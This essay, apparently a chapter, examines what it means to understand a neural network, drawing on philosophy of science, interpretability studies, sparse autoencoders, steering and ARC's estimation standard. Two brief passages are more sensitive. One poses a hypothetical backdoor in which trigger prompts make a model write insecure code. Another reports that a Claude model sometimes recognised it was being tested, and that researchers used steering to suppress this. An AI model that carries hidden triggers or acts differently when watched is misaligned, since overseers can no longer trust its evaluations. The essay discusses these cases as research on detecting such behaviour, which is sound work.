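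We can translate between the clock and pizza algorithms in only one direction. If we know the midpoint that the pizza algorithm uses, we can work out the clock's answer by doubling the midpoint's angle, unless the midpoint is at the centre. But we can't recover the midpoint from the clock's answer. The clock's result for 8 is the same whether the inputs were 4 and 4 or 2 and 6, while the midpoints of those pairs are different distances from the centre. The two algorithms are therefore not equivalent in detail, even if both fit the same general recipe. The dog and breed lists also translate in only one direction, since we can get "dog" from "spaniel" or "terrier" but can't get the breed from "dog".

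This position seems the best of the three because it separates harmless differences from real conflicts. If each of two explanations can be translated into the other, they have the same content. If the translation works in only one direction, one explanation contains more detail, and how much detail we need depends on our purpose, as pluralists say. If neither can be translated into the other, and both are meant to describe the same steps, at least one is wrong.

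But the position needs a limit on what counts as a translation. Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies here too, because a complicated enough translation can connect almost any two algorithms for the same task. Sun and Toneva avoid this by allowing only linear transformations, but this assumes something about how networks store information.

### What this means for understanding

The tests rule out a great many explanations, even when thousands are left. For example, labeling both hidden neurons of the counting network as AND gates can't explain its output. Both neurons would be off for (0, 0) and (1, 0), but the network returns 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

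Some of the remaining explanations are compatible with each other. In the counting network, h₁ is above 0 when at least one input is on, and above 1 when both are. One researcher could label the neuron OR and another could label it AND, and both would be saying something true about it. They would disagree only if each also claimed that the function they named is the step the network uses to reach its answer.

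When explanations conflict, finding one that works doesn't show that a researcher understands the network. If a researcher finds one of the 85 circuits, labels its neurons consistently and stops there, the labels may happen to be right, but the researcher has no reason to prefer them to other sets of labels that fit equally well. Being right by luck isn't enough for understanding, as in Grimm's case of the book whose author guessed.

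The researcher can still understand what the remaining explanations have in common. Whether the clock or the pizza explanation is right, the networks place numbers on circles and combine several circles to find the answer. Knowing this is enough to explain why removing circles causes errors, but predicting which sums will go wrong requires the finer details.

Comparing rival explanations can also improve someone's understanding. In the comparing network, "either neuron is active" and "exactly one neuron is active" fit equally well because the two neurons are never active together. A person who has only one of these descriptions may not have noticed this, but someone who can explain why both fit knows how the neurons are related and can say what would have to change for only one description to fit.

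## Can a simplified, partly false explanation give understanding?

Explanations of networks are rarely true in every detail. The formula for the permutation networks describes neurons that share exactly the same vector *a*, but trained neurons match it only approximately. Other sciences also use simplifications, such as frictionless planes and infinite populations. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an *idealisation*. They disagree about whether understanding is *factive*, meaning that it cannot include false claims, or at least not central ones.

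### A gas whose molecules ignore one another

The standard example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of it, T its temperature and R a constant. The model behind the law treats molecules as points that do not attract or repel one another. No real gas is like that. The van der Waals equation is more accurate:

P = nRT ÷ (V − nb) − a(n/V)²

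Here b allows for the space the molecules take up and a for their attraction. These are the two predictions for 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 77 °C:

| Volume | Pressure, ideal gas law | Pressure, van der Waals |
|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 1.164 bar | 1.160 bar |
| 0.25 litres | 116 bar | 82 bar |

The simpler law is off by about a third of 1% in the large container and by more than 40% in the small one.

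Someone who learns the ideal gas law at school seems to understand gases better. Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods", which are useful because they display features they share with the facts. The imaginary gas displays how pressure depends on volume and temperature, and this relationship is nearly the same in a thin real gas. Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and the Facts*, concludes that a factive conception of understanding is too restrictive because it does not do justice to how science works.

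In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin doesn't accept every useful falsehood, because she requires a person's whole account of a subject to be grounded in fact and responsive to evidence. But she doesn't think idealisation is useful only because our minds are limited. She writes that "even an omniscient God would do well to deploy idealized models" to understand the patterns in fluids or populations. One reason, given in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, is that many real regularities show up only under idealising assumptions.

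Strevens thinks the understanding still rests on truths. Physicists know that molecules attract each other, so when they set the attraction to zero, they are signalling that it makes no difference to what they want to explain. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes him as calling the distorted details "explanatory irrelevancies". On this reading, "the molecules do not attract each other" means that attraction hardly affects the pressure of a thin gas, which is true.

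Other philosophers who think understanding requires truth or approximate truth give idealisations a supporting role. Potochnik's *Abandoning Veritism* summarises several of their views. Khalifa holds that understanding requires belief in an approximately true explanation, and that idealisations help people reach one. He and Emily Sullivan argue that the falsehoods in idealisations have only practical value, such as when the ideal gas law simplifies a student's calculations. Lawler holds that idealisations make understanding possible without being part of it, and Pincock holds that a genuine explanation consists only of true propositions.

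Potochnik accepts that one can defend such views but thinks they leave scientific practice unexplained. If truth were the aim, physicists should replace the ideal gas law wherever they have something more accurate, but they often keep it. In her view, treating a gas as simpler than it is shows that the gas fits a broad pattern, which a more accurate description would obscure. She thinks the law has to be approximately true, but the false assumption that leads to it doesn't.

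Both sides would say that a student who took the ideal gas law literally, and so expected carbon dioxide never to turn liquid under pressure, had misunderstood something. They disagree about whether the false assumption is part of a good student's understanding or only a means to it. For someone judging an explanation, knowing which falsehoods help and which mislead matters more than settling that disagreement.

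### When the omitted detail matters

*SIDEs* (2024) describes an idealisation that misled. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, its model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only five kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This blamed farms too much, and the simplification was later dropped. The ideal gas law also contains falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't explain why the nitrogen model misled.

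Some respected models omit details that matter, which is a problem for Strevens's view that the difference lies in whether the omitted detail matters. For example, vampire bats that have failed to feed receive regurgitated blood from other bats, and biologists explain this with a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) follows Potochnik in saying that the modellers leave out the real population size and sexual reproduction *because* these affect the outcome and would hide the pattern of interest.

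Strevens could reply that the model answers a narrower question, why sharing blood can pay off for bats in the long run, and not how many bats share it in a particular cave. The omitted facts may not change the answer to that narrower question. This seems the right standard for judging idealisations, but somebody has to show that the omitted facts make no difference to the answer.

*Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models can't be divided into accurate parts that explain and distorted parts that don't. If so, we can't justify a model's falsehoods one at a time. The model with two identical circuits is a simple example, because omitting either circuit is harmless but omitting both is not.

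### Does accuracy cost understanding?

Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of observations and is right on 83% of a test. The other uses the formula

distance = ½ × g × time²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the formula ignores air resistance, it is right on only 76%. Yet the formula contains something the table lacks, a general relation between time and distance.

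Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists face a real choice of this sort. She borrows a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. The ideal gas law meets this criterion, since anyone can see that halving the volume doubles the pressure. Most people would have to calculate the change in pressure if they used the van der Waals equation instead.

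Chirimuuta's cases include models that relate activity in the brain's motor cortex to arm movements, which engineers use to control robotic limbs. For decades, engineers used a simple algorithm that added up the neurons' preferred directions of movement, weighted by each neuron's activity. It rested on assumptions that researchers now think are false, but a scientist could easily see what it implied. Artificial neural networks predict movements much better, but it is hard to tell from their connection weights what they have learned. Chirimuuta concludes that there is a trade-off between accuracy and understanding in models that represent the functions neurons compute. She adds that a non-factive account of understanding explains this best. If understanding were just a matter of having more truths, it would be odd for the more accurate model to provide less of it.

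Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that this confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps us understand something else. A scientist may have to work hard to interpret a neural network and still learn more about the brain from it than from a simple equation. The gas example supports their point. The van der Waals equation is harder to use than the ideal gas law, but it helps explain why carbon dioxide can turn liquid under pressure, which the ideal gas law cannot explain.

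Their distinction is a good answer for neuroscience, where the network is a tool for studying the brain, but it is less reassuring for interpretability, where the network itself is the object of study. Crook and Kästner grant that more accurate models may be harder to understand, and part of their optimism depends on interpreting networks after training. Chirimuuta anticipated this in a passage they quote, where she argues that even if we could write down a trained network's equations by hand, they would have too many terms and be too nonlinear to be as intelligible as the older models. Understanding such a network will probably require simplifying it.

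### Fleisher's defence of simplified explanations

Fleisher defends this kind of simplification in explainable AI. His main example is LIME. It makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the network's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. In one well-known case, LIME revealed that a classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies.

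Critics including Cynthia Rudin and Boris Babic and colleagues object that such methods only rationalise what the network did. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher puts the objection as an argument:

1. The explanation does not compute the same function as the network.
2. It matches the network's outputs imperfectly.
3. An explanation with both these faults probably gives no significant understanding.
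4. So these explanations give no significant understanding.

He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because the ideal gas law both misrepresents the causes of pressure and makes only roughly correct predictions.

A bad model also has both faults, so Fleisher lists three signs that a misrepresentation in an otherwise successful model is an idealisation and not a mistake. An idealisation makes the model simple enough to follow, flags what makes no difference, and focuses attention on one causal pattern among many. He finds all three signs in LIME. Its equation is simple, it greys out the parts of a picture that did not matter, and it concentrates on small changes to the input, which are often the changes a person refused a loan could make.

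The counting network for XOR shows how narrow that focus can be. If we allow inputs between 0 and 1, the network's output is exactly x₁ + x₂ near (0.2, 0.2) and exactly 2 − x₁ − x₂ near (0.9, 0.9). In a local linear explanation, both inputs would raise the output near the first point and lower it near the second. Each explanation is accurate where it applies, but we couldn't learn from either one that the network counts.

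The comparison with gases is weakest on whether a simplification flags what is irrelevant. Physicists have independent evidence of when the attraction between molecules is negligible, so they know when they can set it to zero. When LIME gives part of a picture zero weight, that weight comes from the fitting procedure, and the user may have no other evidence that the part was irrelevant. Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues also noticed the resemblance to scientific models, but they took it as a reason to doubt that most of these methods provide understanding. Fleisher concedes that different methods often disagree about which features mattered, that adversaries can fool some of them, and that successful uses may be rare at present. He defends the approach in principle, and thinks we should judge these explanations as we judge other scientific models, by how well they predict and by their other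 theoretical virtues.

### Stand-ins that matched only on familiar inputs

A simplified explanation that predicts a model's behavior well on one set of inputs may not do so on another. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) by building simplified versions of small transformers and comparing them with the originals.

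The study's first transformers had two layers, with one attention head in each, and learned to close brackets of 20 types. For example, after "( [ ]" the correct closing bracket is ")". The 200,000 training sequences had brackets nested up to ten deep. The trained models appeared to compute each position's nesting depth, then use it to attend to the last bracket still open.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention head in three ways. The first kept only the few directions along which its activity varied most. The second sorted the activity into clusters and replaced each value with the centre of its cluster. The third made the head attend to a single position instead of spreading its attention. They then compared each simplified version with the original on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

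| Test sequences | Original model | Stand-in with a few directions | Stand-in with single-position attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns, new bracket types | Perfect | Nearly always agrees, even with four directions | Agrees closely |
| New patterns | Nearly perfect | Disagrees considerably more often | Agrees closely |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% correct | Misses some cases the original gets right | Slightly better than the original |

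The clusters also matched the original model better on familiar patterns than on new ones. Someone would have underestimated how well the model handles new sequences by relying on the directions or the clusters, and overestimated how well it handles deep nesting by relying on single-position attention.

The errors suggest this happened because the simplified activity captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which may be enough for familiar sequences. A simplified version with eight directions made much the same mistakes as the original at shallow depths but failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. A feature that accounts for little of the variation in a model's activity can still be essential for some inputs.

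Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified stand-ins agreed with the original models more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The researchers found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because human code contains other clues to the right bracket. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such words to 75% for Java and as little as 61% for the other languages.

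The models were small, and the stand-ins simplified only attention. Fitting the stand-ins to a wider range of examples might have closed some of the gaps. But neuroscientists have had the same trouble. Early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids, which could not have revealed the cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

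A sparse autoencoder also produces a simplified stand-in. If h is the model's activity at some layer and D(z) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, then

h = D(z) + e

where e is the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activity that the listed patterns don't account for. Some of it may come from patterns missing from the list. But the penalty on the total amount of pattern can cause an error even when the list is right. Suppose the activity is exactly 3 units of a listed pattern of length 1, and λ is 1. Training then minimises (3 − z)² + z, which is smallest when z is 2.5, so half a unit goes missing.

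The reconstruction error in large models has been substantial. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activity at one layer unexplained. The same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million patterns on GPT-4's activity. When they replaced the activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

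Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing GPT-2's activity with a reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than adding a random error of the same size did. Researchers can restore the original activity exactly by adding the reconstruction error back in, but then the model's behaviour depends partly on something they have measured and not explained.

### A test for what an explanation drops

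A simplification is harmless for a given question if what it leaves out cannot change the answer. For a 25-litre container built for 2 bar, the ideal gas law predicts that the carbon dioxide will reach 1.16 bar. The law correctly implies that the container will hold, because the attraction between molecules, which it ignores, has too small an effect to change the answer. For a quarter-litre flask built for 100 bar, the law predicts 116 bar, which wrongly implies that the flask will fail. Similarly, the nitrogen model could safely have been used to estimate how much nitrogen from a road lands within a kilometre of it, but not to work out how much nitrogen comes from roads and how much from farms.

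For a network, we can sometimes settle the matter with a bound. Suppose a layer feeds directly into the scores for two answers, A and B, and let w be the weights that give A's lead over B. Then

lead = w·h = w·D(z) + w·e

The last term is the effect of the error, and it can't be larger than the length of w times the length of e. If this product is smaller than the reconstructed lead, the error can't change which answer wins. For example, if w has length 2, e has length 0.3 and the reconstructed lead is 1, the error can change the lead by at most 0.6, so A still wins. Compact proofs use the same comparison.

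An average error doesn't give this assurance. Suppose 990 of 1,000 prompts are ordinary and the other ten contain a trigger that makes the model write insecure code. The reconstructed lead is 1 on every prompt, and w again has length 2.

| | Error, ordinary prompts | Error, trigger prompts | Average error | Largest possible change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autoencoder | 0.1 | 2 | 0.119 | 4 |
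| Second autoencoder | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first autoencoder has both the smaller average error and the smaller mean squared error. But its error could reverse the answer on all ten trigger prompts, which matter most to a safety researcher. The second autoencoder can't give the wrong answer on any of the thousand prompts.

A failed test leaves the question open because the bound is for the worst case. If w is (2, 0) and e is (0, 2), the error has no effect on the lead. If e is (−2, 0), the lead falls from 1 to −3. Researchers can check the error's actual effect on any prompt they run. To make claims about prompts they haven't run, they need an upper limit on the error that holds for all of them. Errors measured on familiar bracket sequences would not have provided such a limit for deeper nesting. A limit is also much harder to find in earlier layers, because the error passes through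 the rest of the model.

The test is less exact for questions about why something happens, but it still applies. Pressure doubles when we halve the volume because the molecules hit the walls twice as often. Attraction and molecular size only change the factor from 2 to 1.993 in the 25-litre container, so this explanation still holds. But attraction between molecules is part of why carbon dioxide turns liquid when we compress it at room temperature, so an explanation that leaves out attraction can't tell us why this happens, however accurate its other predictions are.

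Philosophers on both sides could accept this test. Strevens could say that it checks whether an omitted factor is really irrelevant, and Elgin that it checks whether a falsehood is true enough for its purpose.

### False parts and true parts

An explanation can have false parts and still be right as a whole. Suppose training had produced this slightly untidy version of the counting network:

h₁ = max(0, 1.02x₁ + 0.97x₂)
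h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 1.96h₂

The explanation "h₁ counts the ones, and the output subtracts two when both are on" is now false, since h₁ doesn't quite count and the output doesn't quite subtract two. But it still explains why (1, 1) gives roughly 0. The details it leaves out change the four outputs by at most 0.03, far too little to change the results when we round them to 0 or 1.

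The early findings about the permutation networks had the opposite fault. They were true of individual neurons but did not explain how the neurons work together, and measuring each neuron more precisely would not have explained it either.

False parts and missing parts of an explanation need different remedies. Researchers can correct the false parts or show that the errors are too small to matter, and reducing a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is progress of this kind. But even a perfect reconstruction, with every pattern correctly labelled, would only list what is active at one layer. Researchers would still have to find out how later layers combine the patterns to produce an answer.

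## Is it enough to predict and control a model?

Whether a simplification is harmless depends on what someone wants to know. Many people who work with language models want to know only what a model will do and how to make it do something else. A pragmatic researcher may say that reliable answers to both questions are enough. Several philosophers sympathize with this view because they define understanding by what it enables a person to do.

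### What someone who understands can do

*Understanding Why* (Alison Hills, 2016) gives the most explicit list of what a person who understands can do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hills's view, to understand why something happened, someone who has only been told the explanation, like the car owner whose mechanic blamed the ignition switch, must also be able to reason with the connection. Hills lists six abilities, which we can apply to the fact that the counting network for XOR returns 0 on (1, 1).

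| Ability | In the counting network |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow the account of counting and subtracting |
| Explain it in one's own words | Give that account without reciting it |
| Infer the result from the reason | Two are on and h₂ subtracts two, so the output is 0 |
| Infer a similar result from a similar reason | If h₂ subtracted only one, the output would be 1 |
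| Find the reason, given the result | The output is 0, so h₂ must have cancelled the count |
| Find a similar reason, given a similar result | A damaged copy returns 2, so h₂ has probably stopped working |

The student who memorised the four outputs can't do the fourth or the last of these, because the table only covers the undamaged network.

But the student could cheat by changing the −2 to −1 in a copy of the network, running it and reading off the answer. Since having a copy isn't enough for understanding, correct predictions can't be enough either. An ability account therefore also needs a condition on how the person arrives at them.

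De Regt's criterion does this, since it asks scientists to recognise a theory's characteristic consequences *without* exact calculation. In the podcast interview *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (Brain Inspired, 2025), he traces the idea to the quantum physicists of the 1920s. Heisenberg's theory consisted of matrices, and Schrödinger thought nobody could understand atoms through a theory that offered no picture of them. De Regt sided with neither, adapting his criterion from a definition of understanding in Heisenberg's paper on the uncertainty relations but treating pictures as one tool among several. In his view, scientists explain a phenomenon by using a theory to build a model of it, which they can only do if they have the skills to use that theory.

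Intelligibility therefore depends on the person and the period. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, say that the theories that meet the criterion can change over time. Someone trained in group theory can see why the permutation circuit treats all 14,400 questions alike, while other readers have to work through the algebra. An experienced user may be able to guess without calculation which prompts a chatbot will refuse, but this doesn't meet the criterion, because de Regt also requires an explanation based on a theory.

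### Astronomers and eclipses

Astronomers understand many things they can't control, such as lunar eclipses. Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, therefore argues that understanding something requires only a mental representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this includes correcting small mistakes in the representation and using altered versions of it to draw conclusions about similar cases.

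Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from a cycle of 223 lunar months, or about 18 years. The cycle gives good dates, but it doesn't show what would happen if the moon's orbit weren't tilted. The orbit is tilted by about five degrees, so at most full moons the moon passes above or below the earth's shadow. An astronomer who knows this can conclude that without the tilt there would be an eclipse every month.

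Christoph Kelp objects to accounts like Wilkenfeld's with an imaginary being who knows everything, including which claims follow from which, but never infers or predicts anything. He says this being surely understands everything. A defender could deny this by holding that understanding takes more than knowing propositions, even all of them. And if the being could draw inferences but doesn't, it would meet Wilkenfeld's standard, which is about what a person *could* do.

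A more serious worry for interpretability is that a false representation can be easy to manipulate. A researcher may have a tidy story about a model that lets her answer any question about it quickly but wrongly. According to *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* (2023), a person understands something if she can manipulate a representation of it to serve the interests that matter in her situation, even if the representation is inaccurate. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, treats accuracy and ability as two separate standards for judging understanding. This seems better suited to neural networks, because it lets us say that an engineer does very well by one standard and badly by the other.

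### Skill without theory

In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart defends a kind of understanding that consists in practical skill. A person understands a system in this sense if she has the skills to "robustly and successfully manipulate" it to achieve her goals and deserves credit for gaining those skills.

Skills differ from mere abilities here. Someone with perfect eyesight sees more detail than someone with slightly worse eyesight, but does not understand more as a result. A radiologist who can find a tumour in an x-ray had to learn how, does it deliberately and could teach it. Stuart would credit her with understanding even if she can't state her method. He cites a four-year study of ecologists by the philosopher Luana Poliseli, in which skills often developed before anyone had made the corresponding methods explicit. He would also credit understanding to chemists who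 skilfully produced and measured combustion while believing that burning things released phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist.

This account fits an engineer who has spent years getting language models to produce the outputs she wants. She may understand what can be done with a model without understanding why any of it works. Stuart doesn't think this pragmatic understanding replaces explanatory understanding. He argues that grasping an explanation is itself a skilled activity, so explanatory understanding often depends on pragmatic understanding.

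It also requires skill to be robust, so a lucky fix wouldn't count as skill. Stuart considers a skill more developed the better it holds up when the environment changes.

### A fix that nobody can explain

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case of controlling a model without understanding it. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as it operated live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have.

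A probe could predict these mistakes from the model's activity before the model had written a word, with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. Aghzal and colleagues then used a probe's direction for *steering*, pushing the model's activity along that direction as it runs. This corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. If those rates held for every action, invented actions would fall from 326 per thousand to about 96, including 47 that steering had introduced.

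That is a large improvement, but the attempts to explain the mistake were much less successful. Adjusting attention heads and layers corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions. The researchers also scrambled the model's record of the action list to test whether the model relied on the list when it chose correctly. Sometimes it did, but in about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element earlier and could recover it from its own history.

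When the researchers changed the list from JSON, a data format, to ordinary numbered lines, steering lost much of its effect, even though the available actions stayed the same. The direction had apparently mixed information about the coming mistake with information about the page's format. Nobody could have predicted this from an existing explanation, so the researchers had to find out by trying it.

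The engineers did control the model, but their control was fragile and failed where someone who knew the mechanism might have expected trouble. The case shows that engineers can have a high success rate on one set of examples and still be almost unable to answer Hills's fourth question, about what would happen if things were slightly different. It doesn't prove that control always needs insight, since another team might find a direction that works in every format and still have no idea why.

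### Feeling sure and predicting badly

People can also feel that they understand something without being able to predict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Carl Hempel kept understanding out of his influential theory of explanation partly because a poor explanation can satisfy someone completely. De Regt answered that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding itself, which allowed philosophers to study understanding without relying on the feeling.

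Experiments in Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002) support him. Participants rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then wrote out, step by step, how the devices worked. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell, because trying to explain the devices had shown them that they couldn't.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran a similar check on explanations of AI models. Participants saw a classifier's answers to some inputs and predicted its answers to others, before and after seeing explanations of the kind LIME produces. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on text and tables of data. Most made no clear difference to how accurate the predictions were, although LIME helped with tables. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did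 not indicate which ones had helped them.

Making a model simpler and showing people how it works can help them predict its output without helping them catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants could see the model's formula, and some were given a version that used only two facts about each apartment. People who saw the short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, perhaps because they had too much information to attend to.

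The models were small, and most participants weren't interpretability researchers. A specialist who has spent months on one circuit may judge her own understanding better. But she can easily check it by writing down what she expects from an experiment before she runs it, and these results give no reason to think her confidence could replace that check.

### The argument about usefulness

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published results that led it to change its plans. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, by Lewis Smith and colleagues, compared two ways of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot: classifiers built on sparse autoencoders, and an ordinary linear probe, which learns a direction from labelled examples and needs no list of patterns.

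| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activity | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder pattern | Did not fit even the training examples well | Poor |
| About 20 autoencoder patterns | Good | Clearly worse than the probe |

The researchers had hoped for the opposite result on new kinds of prompt. If the patterns were the model's own concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should have been less likely to rely on coincidences in the training data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on new prompts than one trained on the original activity, which suggests that the reconstruction error contained some of the information needed for the task. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower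 priority.

Other comparisons from 2025 had similar results. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on 113 datasets, including versions with few examples or wrong labels. Adding autoencoder probes to a set of standard methods did not reliably improve performance. *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering, found that asking the model in the prompt worked better than any method that changed its activity, and that sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

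These tests all start with a concept that somebody has already named. This gives a probe an advantage, because it gets labelled examples of that concept, while the autoencoder learned its list without them. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results come from testing autoencoders on the wrong task. Researchers looking for unknown concepts can't train a probe, because they can't label examples of a concept they haven't identified.

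DeepMind's team drew a wider conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, December 2025). They had moved away from trying to reverse engineer networks completely. Instead, they would pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on tasks that stand in for the real problem. One of their examples was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Researchers used simple steering to suppress directions associated with this recognition and see how the model would behave without it. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognises tests.

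Leo Gao, who had led the work on GPT-4's autoencoder, defended the older aim a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared the choice to debugging. A programmer can change lines until a fault goes away, or inspect the running program until she finds the cause, which gives her a better chance of predicting where the fault will return. Gao also argued that researchers can measure the ambitious programme's progress by checking whether the circuits they find get smaller while still accounting for the behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), he and colleagues trained small models in which nearly all the weights are zero. The circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

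Orgad and colleagues (2026) also want people to be able to act on interpretability findings. They argue that the field lacks standards for judging this, and that few findings have led to concrete improvements. Aghzal and colleagues cite this argument and even include usefulness in their definition of "explain".

That seems a mistake, because it makes it harder to state the most interesting result in their own paper, which is that they improved the model but could not say why it failed. A practical comparison is a fair test of a claim that a method is useful, and the DeepMind results count heavily against many such claims about sparse autoencoders. But it is a weak test of whether an explanation is true. Darwin would probably have lost a competition against experienced pigeon breeders in 1859, even though his theory of natural selection was largely right.

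Pragmatists can fairly reply to the Darwin example that for every theory that proved useful decades later, many never did. Researchers are poor judges of which kind they are working on, whereas usefulness is at least hard to fake. Much of the disagreement is therefore about time. If advanced AI systems arrive within a few years, a method that takes twenty years to become useful won't help with them. Someone could accept everything Gao says about the value of knowing causes and still choose to work on probes.

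### Predicting a model for less than it costs to run

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed an ambitious and measurable standard for explanations. We can already estimate how often a model is right by running it on a random sample of inputs. ARC wants an explanation to let us estimate this from the weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

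A made-up network shows what this involves. It reads two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and reports which is smaller. It should say "the first" whenever x₂ is greater than x₁, but training has left it slightly off, and it says "the first" when

x₂ > 1.1 × x₁

Suppose the inputs are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero. If we plot the pairs on a plane, every direction from the centre is equally likely. The network is wrong only when a pair falls between the line x₂ = x₁, which rises at 45°, and the line x₂ = 1.1x₁, which rises at 47.7°. The gap of 2.7° occurs on both sides of the centre, so

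error rate = 2 × 2.73° ÷ 360° = 1.5%

Sampling would need about 15,000 runs to get an estimate that is typically within a tenth of a percentage point, whereas the calculation needs one angle. The calculation also shows where the errors are and gives the answer for altered networks. If the number were 1.3, the error rate would be 4.1%.

Estimating a model's behaviour from its structure is attractive for safety mainly because it might detect rare dangerous behaviour that random testing would probably miss. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a one in a thousand chance of including such an input.

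Exact calculations like this one aren't feasible for larger networks. A compact proof assumes the worst case for whatever it can't explain. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC proposed instead treating quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a reason to think they are related. If each of two conditions holds for 10% of inputs, the first guess is that both hold for 1%. If somebody then finds that the same neuron triggers both, the estimate rises to 10%. Such an estimate can be wrong, unlike a proof, but it doesn't become useless as soon as small unexplained errors accumulate.

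Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, suggested a way to score explanations in a 2024 post on what he called *surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left in the behaviour, given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with a probability of one half counts as one bit, and an event with a probability of 1/1,024 counts as ten. Suppose a network with ten on-off inputs returns 1 for all 1,024 combinations. If we treat the outputs as coin flips, that is 1,024 bits of surprise. A table of the outputs would account for all of them, but the table itself contains 1,024 bits, so the total stays the same. Now suppose someone notices that the constant added to the last neuron is too large for any input to cancel. If only one network in 1,024 would have such a constant by chance, the constant counts as ten bits of surprise, but it explains every output, so the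 total falls from 1,024 bits to 10.

This gives a reason why memorising a network's outputs doesn't amount to understanding it, and the reason doesn't depend on anybody's feeling of insight.

How far can anyone meet ARC's standard? In January 2026, Hilton presented AlgZoo, a collection of networks trained on simple tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. One task is to read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. The networks for it read one number at a time and keep a running record in d neurons. For a list of n numbers they have

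d + d² + nd

weights, for taking in each number, updating the record and choosing an answer. With four neurons and three numbers, that is 4 + 16 + 12 = 32. Hilton reported that this was the largest network he and his colleagues more or less fully understood. With 16 neurons and ten numbers there are 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 weights, and despite considerable effort they had not fully understood that network.

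These figures look terrible beside language models with billions of parameters, but they reflect a stricter standard than the one used for most published explanations. Researchers who describe one circuit in a large model usually don't say how often the model will be right. A standard can also be too strict. Many physicists understand turbulence to some extent without being able to predict the flow in a particular pipe with less computation than a simulation needs.

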